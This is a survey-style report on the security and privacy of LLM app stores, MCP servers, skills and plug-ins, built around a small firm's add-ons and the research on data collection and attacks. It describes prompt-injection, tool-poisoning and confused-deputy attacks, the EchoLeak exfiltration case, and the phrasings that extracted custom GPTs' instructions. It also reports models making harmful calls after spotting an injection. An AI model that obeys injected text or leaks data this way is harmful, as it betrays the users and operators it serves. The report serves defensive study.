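# Security and privacy of LLM app stores and agent add-ons, and what a decoupled architecture would change

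## What LLM app stores and agent add-ons are, and what makes them closed

An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, can search a mailbox or look up a customer only when connected to software that does those things. Third parties write much of that software. An add-on is any third-party extension of an assistant, whether a custom chatbot, a plug-in, a skill, a connected app or a tool server. An LLM app store is a catalogue, run by a platform company or a community, from which users install or open add-ons. When OpenAI announced its own catalogue for ChatGPT in *Introducing the GPT Store*, it reported that users had made over 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT in the two months since it first let them do so.

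Add-ons create a security problem because the assistant handles their text and code, usually written by strangers, alongside the user's own mail and files.

### How an assistant runs an add-on

A language model alone can only emit text. That text may contain useful instructions, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another process", as OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins*, the launch post for its first add-ons. That process is the host, the program that runs the model, loads add-ons and carries out the model's tool calls. ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, are both hosts. The host communicates with the model through the context, which is all the text the model reads at one time: instructions, conversation, files, tool descriptions and tool results.

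In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, a tool call takes five steps. The example is a question about the weather.

1. The host sends the model the user's question ("what is the weather in Paris?") and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, here `get_weather`, a description of when to use it, and a schema of the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call: `get_weather`, location Paris. Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
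3. The host runs the code for that tool, or passes the request to an outside service that does, and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees.
4. The host sends the model a second request, which contains the tool definition, the original question, the tool call and the result.
5. The model writes the answer for the user, or proposes another tool call, and the cycle goes round again.

Step 1 gives the model text written by the add-on's author before the user has asked for anything from that add-on. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions, and bills for them as input. Its newer models can also search for tools and load a definition only when they need it. The tool call takes effect at step 3. Because the host is an ordinary program, it can refuse the call at that point, ask the user first or remove an argument. Most useful defences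 act on what enters the context or on what leaves it at step 3.

### Prompt injection

Labels in the context separate the user's words from a tool's output, but only the model's training keeps it from following instructions that appear in that output. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a hotel's web page before a trip. Someone has added a line at the foot of the page, in white text on a white background, telling assistants to end their summary with a haiku about cheese. If the summary includes the haiku, the injection has worked. The haiku is harmless, but it shows that a stranger with no account at the employee's firm can give instructions to the firm's assistant. If the hidden line had asked for a copy of the latest invoice, and a mail tool had been in the same context, the model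 could have proposed emailing the invoice as readily as it proposes any other call.

The problem slightly predates the first ChatGPT add-ons. On 1 March 2023, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) shared a demonstration against Microsoft's Bing Chat in which text planted in an open web page silently made the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing personal information. OpenAI then had testers attack its plug-ins before release. The testers found that plug-ins without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received. An add-on can carry someone else's attack, as when a legitimate search tool fetches a malicious page, or its author can be the attacker and write malicious text into the tool's description or results.

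### The kinds of add-on

Vendors have reused the same few names for different products, so it helps to check what each add-on contains and where it runs.

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a builder can configure without writing code. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, it can include written instructions, uploaded reference files, built-in capabilities such as web search, and either connected apps or Actions, but not both. A connected app links ChatGPT to the user's account on a service such as Slack, while an Action lets the GPT call an outside service that the builder has defined. The GPT runs inside ChatGPT, but the service behind an Action runs wherever its operator hosts it.

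A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. The host loads it in stages, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates with a skill for PDF files. At startup, the agent places the name and description of every installed skill in its system prompt. When a task seems to match, the model reads the skill's main file, `SKILL.md`. It opens a separate file on filling in forms only if there is a form to fill in. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts a form's fields. The model can run this script without reading it into the context, and a person who reads only `SKILL.md` will not see its code. A skill has no server of its own. Its text goes to the model, and its scripts run wherever the host executes code, which for Claude Code may well be the user's laptop.

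An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that hosts use to find and call outside tools and data sources. The server checks each request, performs the operation and returns the result, according to OpenAI's *MCP server*. MCP servers often run on their developer's infrastructure, though some run on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *Skills* recommends that the server provide live data and controlled actions, while the skill specifies which tool to call, in what order, and what to do with an incomplete result.

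A plug-in, in the current sense, is a package that bundles skills, connected apps or MCP servers to be installed in a host. It can also carry hooks, commands that run at set points in the host's operation. A single plug-in therefore often runs in several places. Under the design in OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, one package may put instructions into the context, call a server on its developer's machines, and need hook scripts on the machine where the agent works.

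An agent framework, by contrast, is a software library, such as LangChain, for building programs in which a model plans steps and calls tools. A developer who uses one is in effect writing a host, and can run it anywhere. In *The Next Frontier of LLM Applications*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2025) treat app stores and agent frameworks as the two main ways LLM applications have developed.

The products have followed one another quickly. OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, when Willison (2023) predicted that the feature could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups". The GPT Store followed on 10 January 2024 (*OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom ChatGPT Apps*, 2024), and OpenAI discontinued the original plug-ins that April, according to the course provider Coursera. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). In October 2025 it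 added plug-ins to Claude Code (on the 9th, according to Composio's *Improving your coding workflow with Claude Code Plugins*, 2025) and skills a week later. That December it made the skill format an open standard and donated MCP to a new Agentic AI Foundation (Willison, 2025). According to Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*, OpenAI opened an apps directory for ChatGPT in the same month, began a separate set of plug-ins for its coding agent Codex in March 2026, and merged the two on 9 July 2026. On 6 August 2026 a group of companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared package format, and OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs in favour of plug-ins.

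### Three senses of "closed"

Hou, Zhao and Wang object that LLM app stores are mostly centralised and proprietary, and propose separating application logic, communication protocols and hardware execution into three layers. But people may mean different things when they call a store closed.

People who call an LLM app store or add-on closed may mean any of three things. Closed distribution means that one company controls what users can find and install. For example, plug-ins for OpenAI's public directory go through submission, review and approval, according to OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*. Closed execution means that one company runs the code, and the customer can't inspect the machine or choose another. A closed format means that the add-on works on only one platform. A custom GPT in the public store is closed in all three senses, apart from any outside service it calls. That may be why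 a critique from early 2025 treated closedness as a single property.

Claude Code has open distribution and leaves execution largely in the user's hands, but its plug-in format is only partly portable. In *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, Anthropic invites anyone to set up a marketplace, which requires only a Git repository with a correctly formatted catalogue file. The host runs on the user's own machine, as do any scripts and hooks in the plug-in. Dash (2026), in *What are Agent Plugins?*, a comparison on a tool vendor's blog, lists subagents, hooks and background monitors among the parts of a Claude Code plug-in that have no standard equivalent elsewhere. The skills and MCP servers inside the package can move to another host, but moving the whole package requires conversion.

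Agent Plugins 1.0, by contrast, is an open format that does not specify how plugins are distributed or executed. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a plugin package as a directory with a small manifest, a folder for skills and a file that lists MCP servers. Any compatible host can find those parts, and it ignores extensions meant for other hosts. Kirschner, one of the format's maintainers, says that each host remains responsible for marketplaces, installation, updates, permissions, approval prompts, sandboxing, publisher identity and signatures. The same package could therefore appear in a directory that OpenAI reviews and in a repository that nobody reviews. The format is not universal. Anthropic did not take part in developing it, but *A Common Standard for AI Agents* reports that a command-line tool can translate a package for Claude Code.

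Neither open nor closed systems are inherently safer. Closed distribution lets one organisation refuse or withdraw a harmful add-on. Open distribution leaves much of that screening to the customer, and Anthropic warns Claude Code users that plug-ins "can execute arbitrary code on your machine with your user privileges". Closed execution can keep such code off the customer's laptop, but it sends the data to somebody else's computer. A closed format mostly affects how hard it is to leave a platform, which becomes a security problem when the customer has a reason to leave and can't.

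### A firm with eight add-ons

A hypothetical firm of 40 people has no security staff. Its office manager looks after the printers, the phones and a commercial AI assistant with eight add-ons.

| Add-on | What staff use it for | Form | What it brings into the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Finding messages, drafting and sending replies | Connected app | Text from anyone who knows a staff address |
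| Calendar | Checking availability, booking meetings | Connected app | Invitations, including those from outsiders |
| Files | Finding and summarising documents | Connected app | Contracts, drafts, documents from suppliers |
| Expenses | Submitting and approving claims | MCP server run by the expenses vendor | Receipts and bank details |
| Customer records | Looking up and updating accounts | MCP server run by the software vendor | Contact details, prices, complaints |
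| Translation | Reading and answering foreign letters | MCP server run by a small outside developer | Whatever text that server returns |
| Web search | Checking facts, suppliers and prices | MCP server run by a search company | Any public web page |
| Charts | Turning figures into graphs | Skill with a script | The skill author's instructions |

Each of the firm's eight add-ons may bring many tools. The *Codex Tool Reference* (2026), a snapshot of one user's session on 31 August 2026, lists 232 tools and 44 skills. Gmail accounts for 21 tools and Google Calendar for 15, so mail and calendar alone could bring the firm 36 tools, each with a description written for the model to read. That user had connected far more than this firm would need (GitHub supplied 89 tools), but even a fraction of the total is more than an office manager will read through.

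The manager's controls are also fairly coarse. If the firm used ChatGPT's Business plan, for example, apps would be on by default, and the manager could make a plug-in available to the whole workspace but not to the sales team alone. Only the Enterprise and Edu plans offer access by custom role, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

The firm wants to protect its customers' records above all, then its mail, its contracts and the bank details on its employees' expense claims. It wants these to reach only the companies that need them for the task. A wrong action can do harm even if nothing leaks, so no outsider should be able to make the assistant send mail in the firm's name, alter a customer's account or approve a payment. The firm would also like to keep the procedures it has written and the permissions it has set if it changes assistant, or if the vendor withdraws the product they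 depend on. Few people would mind if the charts stopped working for a week, but it would be much harder to put things right if one customer's prices reached another customer's inbox.

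## Finding out who receives the user's data

The office manager can't tell from an add-on's name which companies will receive the firm's data, since a tool called "Translate" may send it to one company or four. For each add-on, a data-flow map lists the parties that receive data and what each one gets.

### Drawing the map

Four parties can be involved when an add-on handles a user's data. The platform runs the host and the model. The builder wrote or configured the add-on. The outside service receives the tool call and carries it out. The fourth party is any further service that the outside service may rely on, such as a cloud provider or another company's translation software. One company often fills two of these roles, which leaves fewer companies to identify.

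Data leaves the host in the tool call, so tracing who receives it starts there. The tool's schema lists the arguments the service requests, and the server's address shows where they go. The host may also send other data. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may receive relevant conversation content and relevant memories from earlier chats. Depending on the app, it may also receive the user's IP address, device information, time zone and approximate location. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) adds that an app has no standing access to those memories and receives only what a particular request contains. A request can still include information from a memory, because ChatGPT can draw on memories when it composes the request.

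Suppose the firm uses ChatGPT, and an employee asks it to find a supplier's last message about a delivery and accept the proposed date. ChatGPT sends search terms to the mail provider, which returns the message. The provider already held the mail, but it now learns what the employee was looking for. OpenAI is the new recipient, because the message is now in the model's context. OpenAI says it fetches such content on demand, processes only the retrieved passages and keeps them under the same retention settings as the conversation. If the app supports syncing and an administrator turns it on, OpenAI instead indexes the selected content in advance. ChatGPT gets an access token rather than the employee's password, and keeps the token out of the model's context.

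To translate a letter from a German customer, ChatGPT sends the whole letter to the small developer's server, because the translation tool needs the text. The developer may run a translation model there or pass the letter on to a commercial translation service. The firm has no contract with that service and can't see it from inside ChatGPT, which contacts only the developer's server. The translation then comes back into the context, so OpenAI has both versions.

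| Recipient | Mail | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform (OpenAI) | The request, the retrieved messages, the reply | The request, the letter, the translation |
| Builder | Nothing, if OpenAI or the mail provider built the connector | The letter, because the developer also runs the server |
| Outside service | Search terms and the reply; it already holds the mailbox | The letter, possibly with an IP address and approximate location |
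| Services behind it | The mail provider's existing suppliers | Possibly a translation company and a cloud provider, either of which may get the full letter |

The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill in, because the manager has to rely on the developer's privacy policy or write and ask. Some catalogues help a little. Dify's *Privacy Guidelines*, the rules for its plug-in marketplace, require developers to declare whether a plug-in sends personal data through a third-party service. For the cells above that one, the best evidence is a record of tool calls. OpenAI offers these records to administrators of eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, and they can include the request to an app and the app's response. A firm of 40 on the Business plan probably wouldn't have access to them.

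The map also has to allow for data that services receive but don't need. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on 20 everyday tasks, having marked in advance which personal details each tool needed. In a task about the weather around a cardiology appointment, the weather service needed "Cleveland, OH", but the call contained the clinic's street address and a note about the appointment. Between 81% and 88% of calls contained at least one unneeded detail. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for the best model but only to 76% for the worst. These models are well behind current ones, and Li and Xu chose tasks that contained personal information, so the figures are not the rate for ordinary office work in late 2026. Even so, if the translation tool has an optional field for "background", the model may fill it with the customer's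 payment history to help get the tone right.

### What custom GPTs collected in 2024

The most detailed measurements are of custom GPTs in 2024. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces for 11 December 2026, so these measurements are historical. They show what third parties built for a large store that did little checking.

In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) collected 119,274 GPTs in May 2024, mostly by following links from independent catalogues. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had Actions, which connect a GPT to outside services, but these GPTs had 4,592 distinct Actions between them. Someone other than the GPT's maker ran 82.9% of those Actions.

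Each Action has a specification that describes in ordinary language every piece of data it takes. Wu and colleagues classified the data from these descriptions, without running the Actions. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 descriptions, starting from the data types used in Android's app store. GPT-4o then classified the rest, using the five most similar labelled examples for each. For example, it classified a French phrase meaning "name of the municipality to search for" as "location, city". About a third of the descriptions didn't fit the initial data types, so the team extended the scheme to 24 categories and 145 data types. Reviewers checked 2,013 classifications by hand and found about 92% were right. The method identifies the data listed in an Action's specification, but would miss anything its server collects by other means.

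Half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among GPTs with Actions, 46.5% had one that collected search queries, either in the user's own words or in a processed version. OpenAI prohibited collecting passwords and access keys, yet 9.1% of these GPTs had an Action that collected security credentials. Most of those credentials were API keys, which programs use to log in to other programs. Only 0.7% of these GPTs had an Action that collected passwords.

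An advertising Action called AdIntelli, present in 3.5% of the GPTs with Actions, collected the GPT's name and description along with keywords from the conversation. Wu and colleagues also tested a recipe GPT that combined a recipe service with the advertising service Adzedek. The recipe service received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while Adzedek received the entire query, including health details. A company whose Action is in many GPTs could in principle link one person's conversations across them, though Wu and colleagues showed only that AdIntelli could do this, not that it did.

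Two Actions could bring in other Actions. One came from Zapier, a company that connects online services, and offered GPTs "thousands of actions"; 5.65% of the GPTs with Actions used it. The other, JustPaid, covered payments and accounting. A map of data recipients based only on the configuration of a GPT that used Zapier would have shown Zapier but not the services reached through it.

Wu and colleagues then compared the Actions with their privacy policies. Their software picked out the sentences about data collection and checked each collected item against them, marking it as clearly disclosed, vaguely disclosed, omitted, contradicted or ambiguous. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that covered everything they collected. The abstract calls this clear disclosure, but the group includes Actions whose policies mention their data only in vague terms. The figure may also be too low, because about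 one in seven of the mismatches the software reported was a false alarm, and a single false alarm is enough to exclude an Action. A fairer summary may be that nearly half of the Actions disclosed more than half of what they collected. Among the policies that recurred at least four times, 27% were empty and 5.3% were OpenAI's own.

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) examined 1,568 GPTs with external services between July and October 2024, using a small Llama model to sort the data into four broad classes. It found that 738 of them, or 47%, collected conversational information such as the user's question. This is close to the 46.5% above, although the sample and classifier were different. Much of this collection is legitimate, since a search service needs a query, but a query can contain anything the user typed.

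Wei and Xue also looked for GPTs that collected more personal data than their function required. The model flagged only 18 of 1,293 GPTs, and hand tests confirmed eight. Six of the eight took email addresses without needing them, including a mail-sending GPT that passed the sender's address to an outside server. Another asked for a "desired password" for an online CV, although its server generated its own password. The true number may be higher than eight, because Wei and Xue hand-tested only the GPTs that the model had flagged.

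Popular GPTs seem to have used outside services more often than the rest. For *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), Yan, Yu and colleagues built a tool called GPTs-ThirdSpy that opens a GPT's page, clicks on "Privacy settings" and records the outside domains and policy links shown there. They ran it on the 500 GPTs with the most conversations and reported that 109 relied on third-party services. However, their breakdown of 409 GPTs with no outside service, 79 with one and 12 with several puts the total at 91. The 109 is probably the number of domains, which is how they use the figure elsewhere. The lower figure is still 18% of the sample, about four times the share in the much larger 2024 crawl. Of the policy links, 92 worked, and one of the others still pointed to a placeholder address at example.com.

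### Builders' instructions leak to users

Data can also flow from the builder to the user. Builders often regard a custom GPT's written instructions as trade secrets. Wei and Xue tried to extract them from 10,000 GPTs. Asking directly for the instructions, word for word and in a code block, worked on 95.1%. Where that failed, they disguised the request, for example by telling the GPT to check the spelling of its previous instructions or translate them into French, which raised the total to 98.8%. For about half of the remaining GPTs, they pieced together a working imitation over several rounds of conversation.

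Of the 2,157 GPTs whose instructions included a defence against disclosure, 77.5% still revealed their instructions in response to the plain request. Longer defences with examples of forbidden questions worked better, though some GPTs answered a question that their own instructions listed as forbidden. Wei and Xue did not have the original instructions to compare against, so they repeated the extraction on a sample of 500 GPTs. For about 80% of the sample, they got nearly the same text each time, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up.

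Yan and colleagues did not test whether the files that builders upload for reference leak in the same way, but they cite other research in which such files could be exposed. It is safest for the firm to keep anything users shouldn't see, such as a password or the lowest price the sales team will accept, out of an add-on's instructions and files. Anyone who installs a skill has its folder and can read the contents directly.

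### What the 2026 measurements cover

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 122 apps, the successors of custom GPTs, in ChatGPT's directory in December 2025 and 888 by early May 2026. Each third-party app runs on its developer's own server, so the map for an app has the same shape as the map for an Action. The paper studied how apps can affect each other and did not measure what data they collect. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 counts for ChatGPT's current apps or plug-ins, so the manager can't assume that data collection is as bad as it was with custom GPTs, or that it has improved.

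Researchers have paid more attention to MCP servers, though for related problems. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of 10,655 servers and found that 1,317 (12.4%) could leak credentials or personal data. Their software traces whether sensitive values, such as access tokens, can reach a log file, the tool's result or another place where others might read them. For example, if the firm's expenses server returns a complete failed request as its error message, the claimant's bank details enter the context and so reach the platform, even though the server's code wasn't written to send them there. The analysis finds possible leaks in code, but how often they expose real data is unknown.

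In the other large survey, *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) queried public MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open endpoints (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. Servers returned almost the same ads when asked the same question twice, but substantially different ones when the topic changed or when a neutral question was replaced by one about buying. This does not necessarily mean that the servers profile users. A shop's search results also change with the query, and most of the ads that the researchers could trace to a server's own operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on purchases. The survey could not cover the many servers that require a login, and it did not examine what any server stores.

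### What a closed store can limit

OpenAI states that GPT builders cannot view users' conversations with their GPTs. That covers access through ChatGPT, but a builder who connects an Action to their own server still receives whatever ChatGPT sends there, which in 2024 was often the user's question. OpenAI says of outside services that it "does not audit or control how those services use or store your data". It also advises business customers who add their own MCP server to treat anything sent to it as shared externally. VentureBeat reports that when a user connects an app, ChatGPT shows which types of data it may share and links to the app's privacy policy, and that the developer is responsible from then on.

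Some of the current rules for OpenAI's plug-in directory seem to address the 2024 findings. OpenAI bans advertisements and the collection of passwords and other credentials. A tool may not request the full conversation history or include fields "just in case". Developers must expose each operation separately for review, which rules out a general-purpose tool that fetches further operations later, as Zapier's Action could. They may not track users by IP address or query pattern unless they disclose it, keep it narrow and give users control. OpenAI also refuses unofficial connectors that mainly pass data through to another party's service. For mail, such a connector would add another company that receives the user's data.

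These rules are more effective where OpenAI can see a breach. It can read a tool's schema before listing it, reject a tool that asks for the whole conversation, and spot an advertisement in a test result. It can't see whether the translation developer keeps the letters for ten years or sells them, because that happens on a machine OpenAI doesn't run. For retention and sharing, the rules rely on a published policy, which must give retention periods and the categories of recipients, but not their names. OpenAI also advises developers to remove personal data from their logs and avoid storing raw prompts, but a customer can't check that either.

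Some of the most useful limits don't need a closed store because the host applies them. Li and Xu built a filter that sits between the model and the tool and requires no change to either. It compares each argument with what the tool needs, then deletes, generalises or shortens it, or replaces it with a harmless substitute. A clinic's address, for example, becomes "New York, NY". On 307 real calls, the filter cut their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and every call remained valid for its task. However, it relies on pattern matching, and its basic form recognised only 43% of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. Whoever controls the host can install a similar filter, whether the add-on came from a reviewed directory or a stranger's repository. ChatGPT customers don't control the host, so they have to use the controls OpenAI provides, one of which lets Enterprise administrators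 restrict outgoing mail to approved domains.

A filter can do little for the translation add-on, because the add-on needs the text of the letter to translate it. The filter can and should blank out the customer's name and account number, but the complaint, the prices and the terms have to be sent. Any outside service that does the work needs the data, and what happens to the data afterward depends only on the operator's honesty and competence and on any contract the firm has signed. In this case, the manager can simply remove the add-on, because the model behind the assistant can translate a German letter well by itself, and OpenAI receives the letter either way. The small developer, and everyone who gets data through that developer, would then no longer receive the letters.

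## Checking whether one add-on can steer another

Dropping the translation add-on leaves the firm with seven. The data-flow map lists each add-on's recipients separately, but the model reads all the add-ons' text together, so one can affect a task it isn't used for. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, observed this with AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plug-in for writing Amazon product listings. Its description included an instruction to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled, it answered an Urdu question in English and continued in English for the rest of the session, even though it never called the plug-in.

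### Why add-ons in one context are not separate programs

A phone's operating system gives each app its own memory and lets apps exchange data only through defined channels. Add-ons that share a context have no such boundary. When the model picks a tool and fills in its arguments, anything in the context can influence the choice, including descriptions of tools it won't use and results from earlier calls. Running two MCP servers on different companies' machines protects each server's code and stored data from the other, but doesn't separate their text once the host adds it to the model's context.

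The office manager can run a crude version of the AMZPRO test by asking the same few questions, on tasks unrelated to an add-on, with the add-on switched on and then off. If the answers change, that is a good reason to remove it. The test can easily miss a malicious add-on, though, because its author can write an instruction that applies only in certain cases, such as when somebody sends an invoice.

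### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to look up a supplier's prices on the web and email a summary to the sales team. The search add-on fetches a page where a stranger has planted a fake notice about price enquiries, with instructions to send recent customer quotes to an outside address. If the model treats those instructions as part of the task, it calls the mail add-on. The mail provider receives a well-formed request with the employee's valid access token and sends the message.

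Both add-ons worked as designed, and nobody stole a password. The stranger had no permission to send mail from the firm, but the assistant did. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on MCP systems, includes this class of attack, in which every tool is legitimate but their combination causes harm. Checking the firm's add-ons one at a time would therefore miss the attack.

A better check covers combinations of add-ons. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the terms "source" for a way to influence the system and "sink" for a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. All of the firm's seven add-ons except the charts skill are sources, because they bring in text that an outsider may have written. At least four are sinks: mail, calendar (an invitation can carry text to an outsider), expenses and customer records. Web search is a fifth if it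 can open any address the model supplies, since the address can contain data. With web search included, the six sources and five sinks make 30 combinations, counting those in which one add-on is both. If the mail add-on could save drafts but not send them, six of the 30 could do harm only with a person's help.

Mail can be dangerous on its own. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in mid-2025. While working in the background, Copilot processed an email containing hidden text and sent out confidential data without the user clicking anything. Sinks can also create new sources. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers found some injected text that could make agents in a simulated environment copy it into email replies, files and Slack posts. An instruction that arrived by mail could then reach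 the model days later through the files add-on.

### What ChatGPT plug-ins could do in 2023

Iqbal and colleagues sorted attacks by who attacks whom, so that their list wouldn't depend on any one technique. They started from known attacks on phones, websites and smart-home devices, then checked them against the 268 plug-ins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023. They read each plug-in's description and technical specification, and installed the ones that looked risky. The table gives the main classes.

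| Who could attack whom | What the attacker would gain | Plug-ins with the capability | Example or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on against user | Control of the user's machine | 2 | One server-management plug-in asked for the user's password or private key |
| Add-on against user | The user's account on another service | 27 | A copy of a known plug-in could collect the login |
| Add-on against user | Excess personal data | 35 | A PDF exporter received the conversation, including credentials typed into it |
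| Add-on against user | Influence over the user's choices | 37 | Biased, harmful or false recommendations |
| User against add-on | Disruption of the service | 1 | Excessive or malicious requests |
| Add-on against platform | Control of the session | 6 | AMZPRO's instruction to reply in English |
| Platform against add-on | Requests meant for the add-on | 1 | ChatGPT apparently invented a shop's results |
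| Add-on against add-on | Requests meant for a rival | 12 | A shopping plug-in took requests that mentioned Amazon |
| Add-on against add-on | All requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia's plug-in took travel questions |
| Add-on against add-on | Influence over what another add-on receives | 2 | One plug-in's answer becomes the next one's input |

The counts cover plug-ins that could do these things, whatever their developers intended. Iqbal and colleagues say that bugs or badly defined interfaces may explain some of them. Expedia's case looks more like marketing than an attack. Expedia wrote in its plug-in's description that ChatGPT should "ALWAYS" use it for "ANY" travel query. ChatGPT then sent travel questions to Expedia without asking the user, even though plug-ins from Trip.com and Klook were also on. A malicious developer could use the same technique, and a reviewer who reads the description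 can see the instruction but may not think to object.

All this happened in a store where OpenAI reviewed the plug-ins. When Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings before publication, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed and recommended running each plug-in in a sandbox, with a defined way for plug-ins to exchange data. At least one plug-in developer had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

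### Misleading tool descriptions

MCP spread the same weakness to many more tools. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that hidden instructions in a tool's description could make Claude Desktop and the coding program Cursor leak data, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. The misleading tool never has to run, because its description is already in the context. A manager who searched the tool-call log for the malicious server might find nothing, since the log would contain only the mail add-on's calls to send mail.

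Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first large benchmark for this attack, from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. For each of 1,348 cases, they added one tool with a misleading description to a server's normal list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls it proposed. An attack succeeded if the model called one of the legitimate tools to do what the misleading description asked. Calling the misleading tool itself counted as a failed attack because it would be less stealthy. They did not run the proposed calls to check whether data would leak.

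Across 16 models in 20 settings, some with step-by-step reasoning on and some with it off, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases, so most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the attack text. The most successful attacks (46.7%) kept the user's request but changed a detail, such as the recipient of an email.

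Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often easier to mislead because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the rate at which the small Qwen3-8b model was misled from 14.0% to 41.8%. Model size predicted the results less reliably. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14b did better than both the smaller and larger Qwen3 models. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and many are older.

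*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) is a newer benchmark that ran the tool calls. In July 2026, it tested 18 models against 45 attack scenarios, through 11 agent frameworks and one direct connection to a model. Each test had a legitimate server with five tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, a planted secret, and a receiving server that logged anything sent to it. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 tests that gave a result.

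"Success" covers three different outcomes. In 64.9% of successes, the only evidence was a call that the framework had dispatched, usually to one of the malicious server's own tools. In another 23.0%, the receiving server got a request without the secret. The secret arrived in 12.1% of successes, or 255 tests, which is 2.8% of all tests. The 2.8% figure probably understates the danger, because the malicious server's tools were dummies that sent nothing on, whereas a real attacker would have kept whatever arrived there.

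The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 465 tests (0.4%) against Claude Fable 5 and in 49.7% of tests against Amazon Nova Pro. Newer Anthropic models did much better than older ones, with attacks succeeding 1.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 14.5% against Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's newer model did worse, with the rate rising from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 12.4%. Since newer models do better only at some companies, a firm should look up the results for the model it uses. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

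Attack success rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in the 2026 tests. The two used different scenarios and defined success differently, and either difference could account for much of the gap. Shaikh and Montaruli also took their scenarios from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, so new attacks could succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

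Better models seem unable to fix some versions of the problem. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines a system through which web pages offer tools to agents, and compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three later models. With the later models, average attack success fell in three of the five conditions that relied on misleading wording and stayed the same in the other two. In the two conditions that exploited the way tools register, it fell from 100% to 94% in one and stayed at 100% in the other. There, the model has little evidence of an attack, because the host presents the attacker's tool as the proper one for the job.

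None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined deliberately checks tool descriptions. In nine of the 12 configurations, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, but only because the way it runs tools seldom completed the outgoing call. Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name.

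The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the host should review tool calls. LangChain said its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers as they would any outside service. A firm with no security staff would have to leave that vetting to someone without security training, such as the office manager.

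### Look-alike names

An attacker can also give a tool or a whole add-on the name of a legitimate one. In 2023, OpenAI's store listed two plug-ins called Upskillr that had the same code but different developers. Iqbal and colleagues could not tell whether the second was malicious, because its server didn't respond, and a user choosing between them would have had even less information.

When two tools share a name, the host's handling of the clash strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios in the 2026 tests reused a legitimate tool's name. The Pydantic AI framework refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked those attacks before they reached the model and lowered the framework's overall attack success rate to 16.6%. For five other frameworks, the researchers merged the two tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version, because the frameworks'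 own connectors would have crashed or dropped one of the duplicates. The attack success rates for those five therefore reflect a worst case for name clashes.

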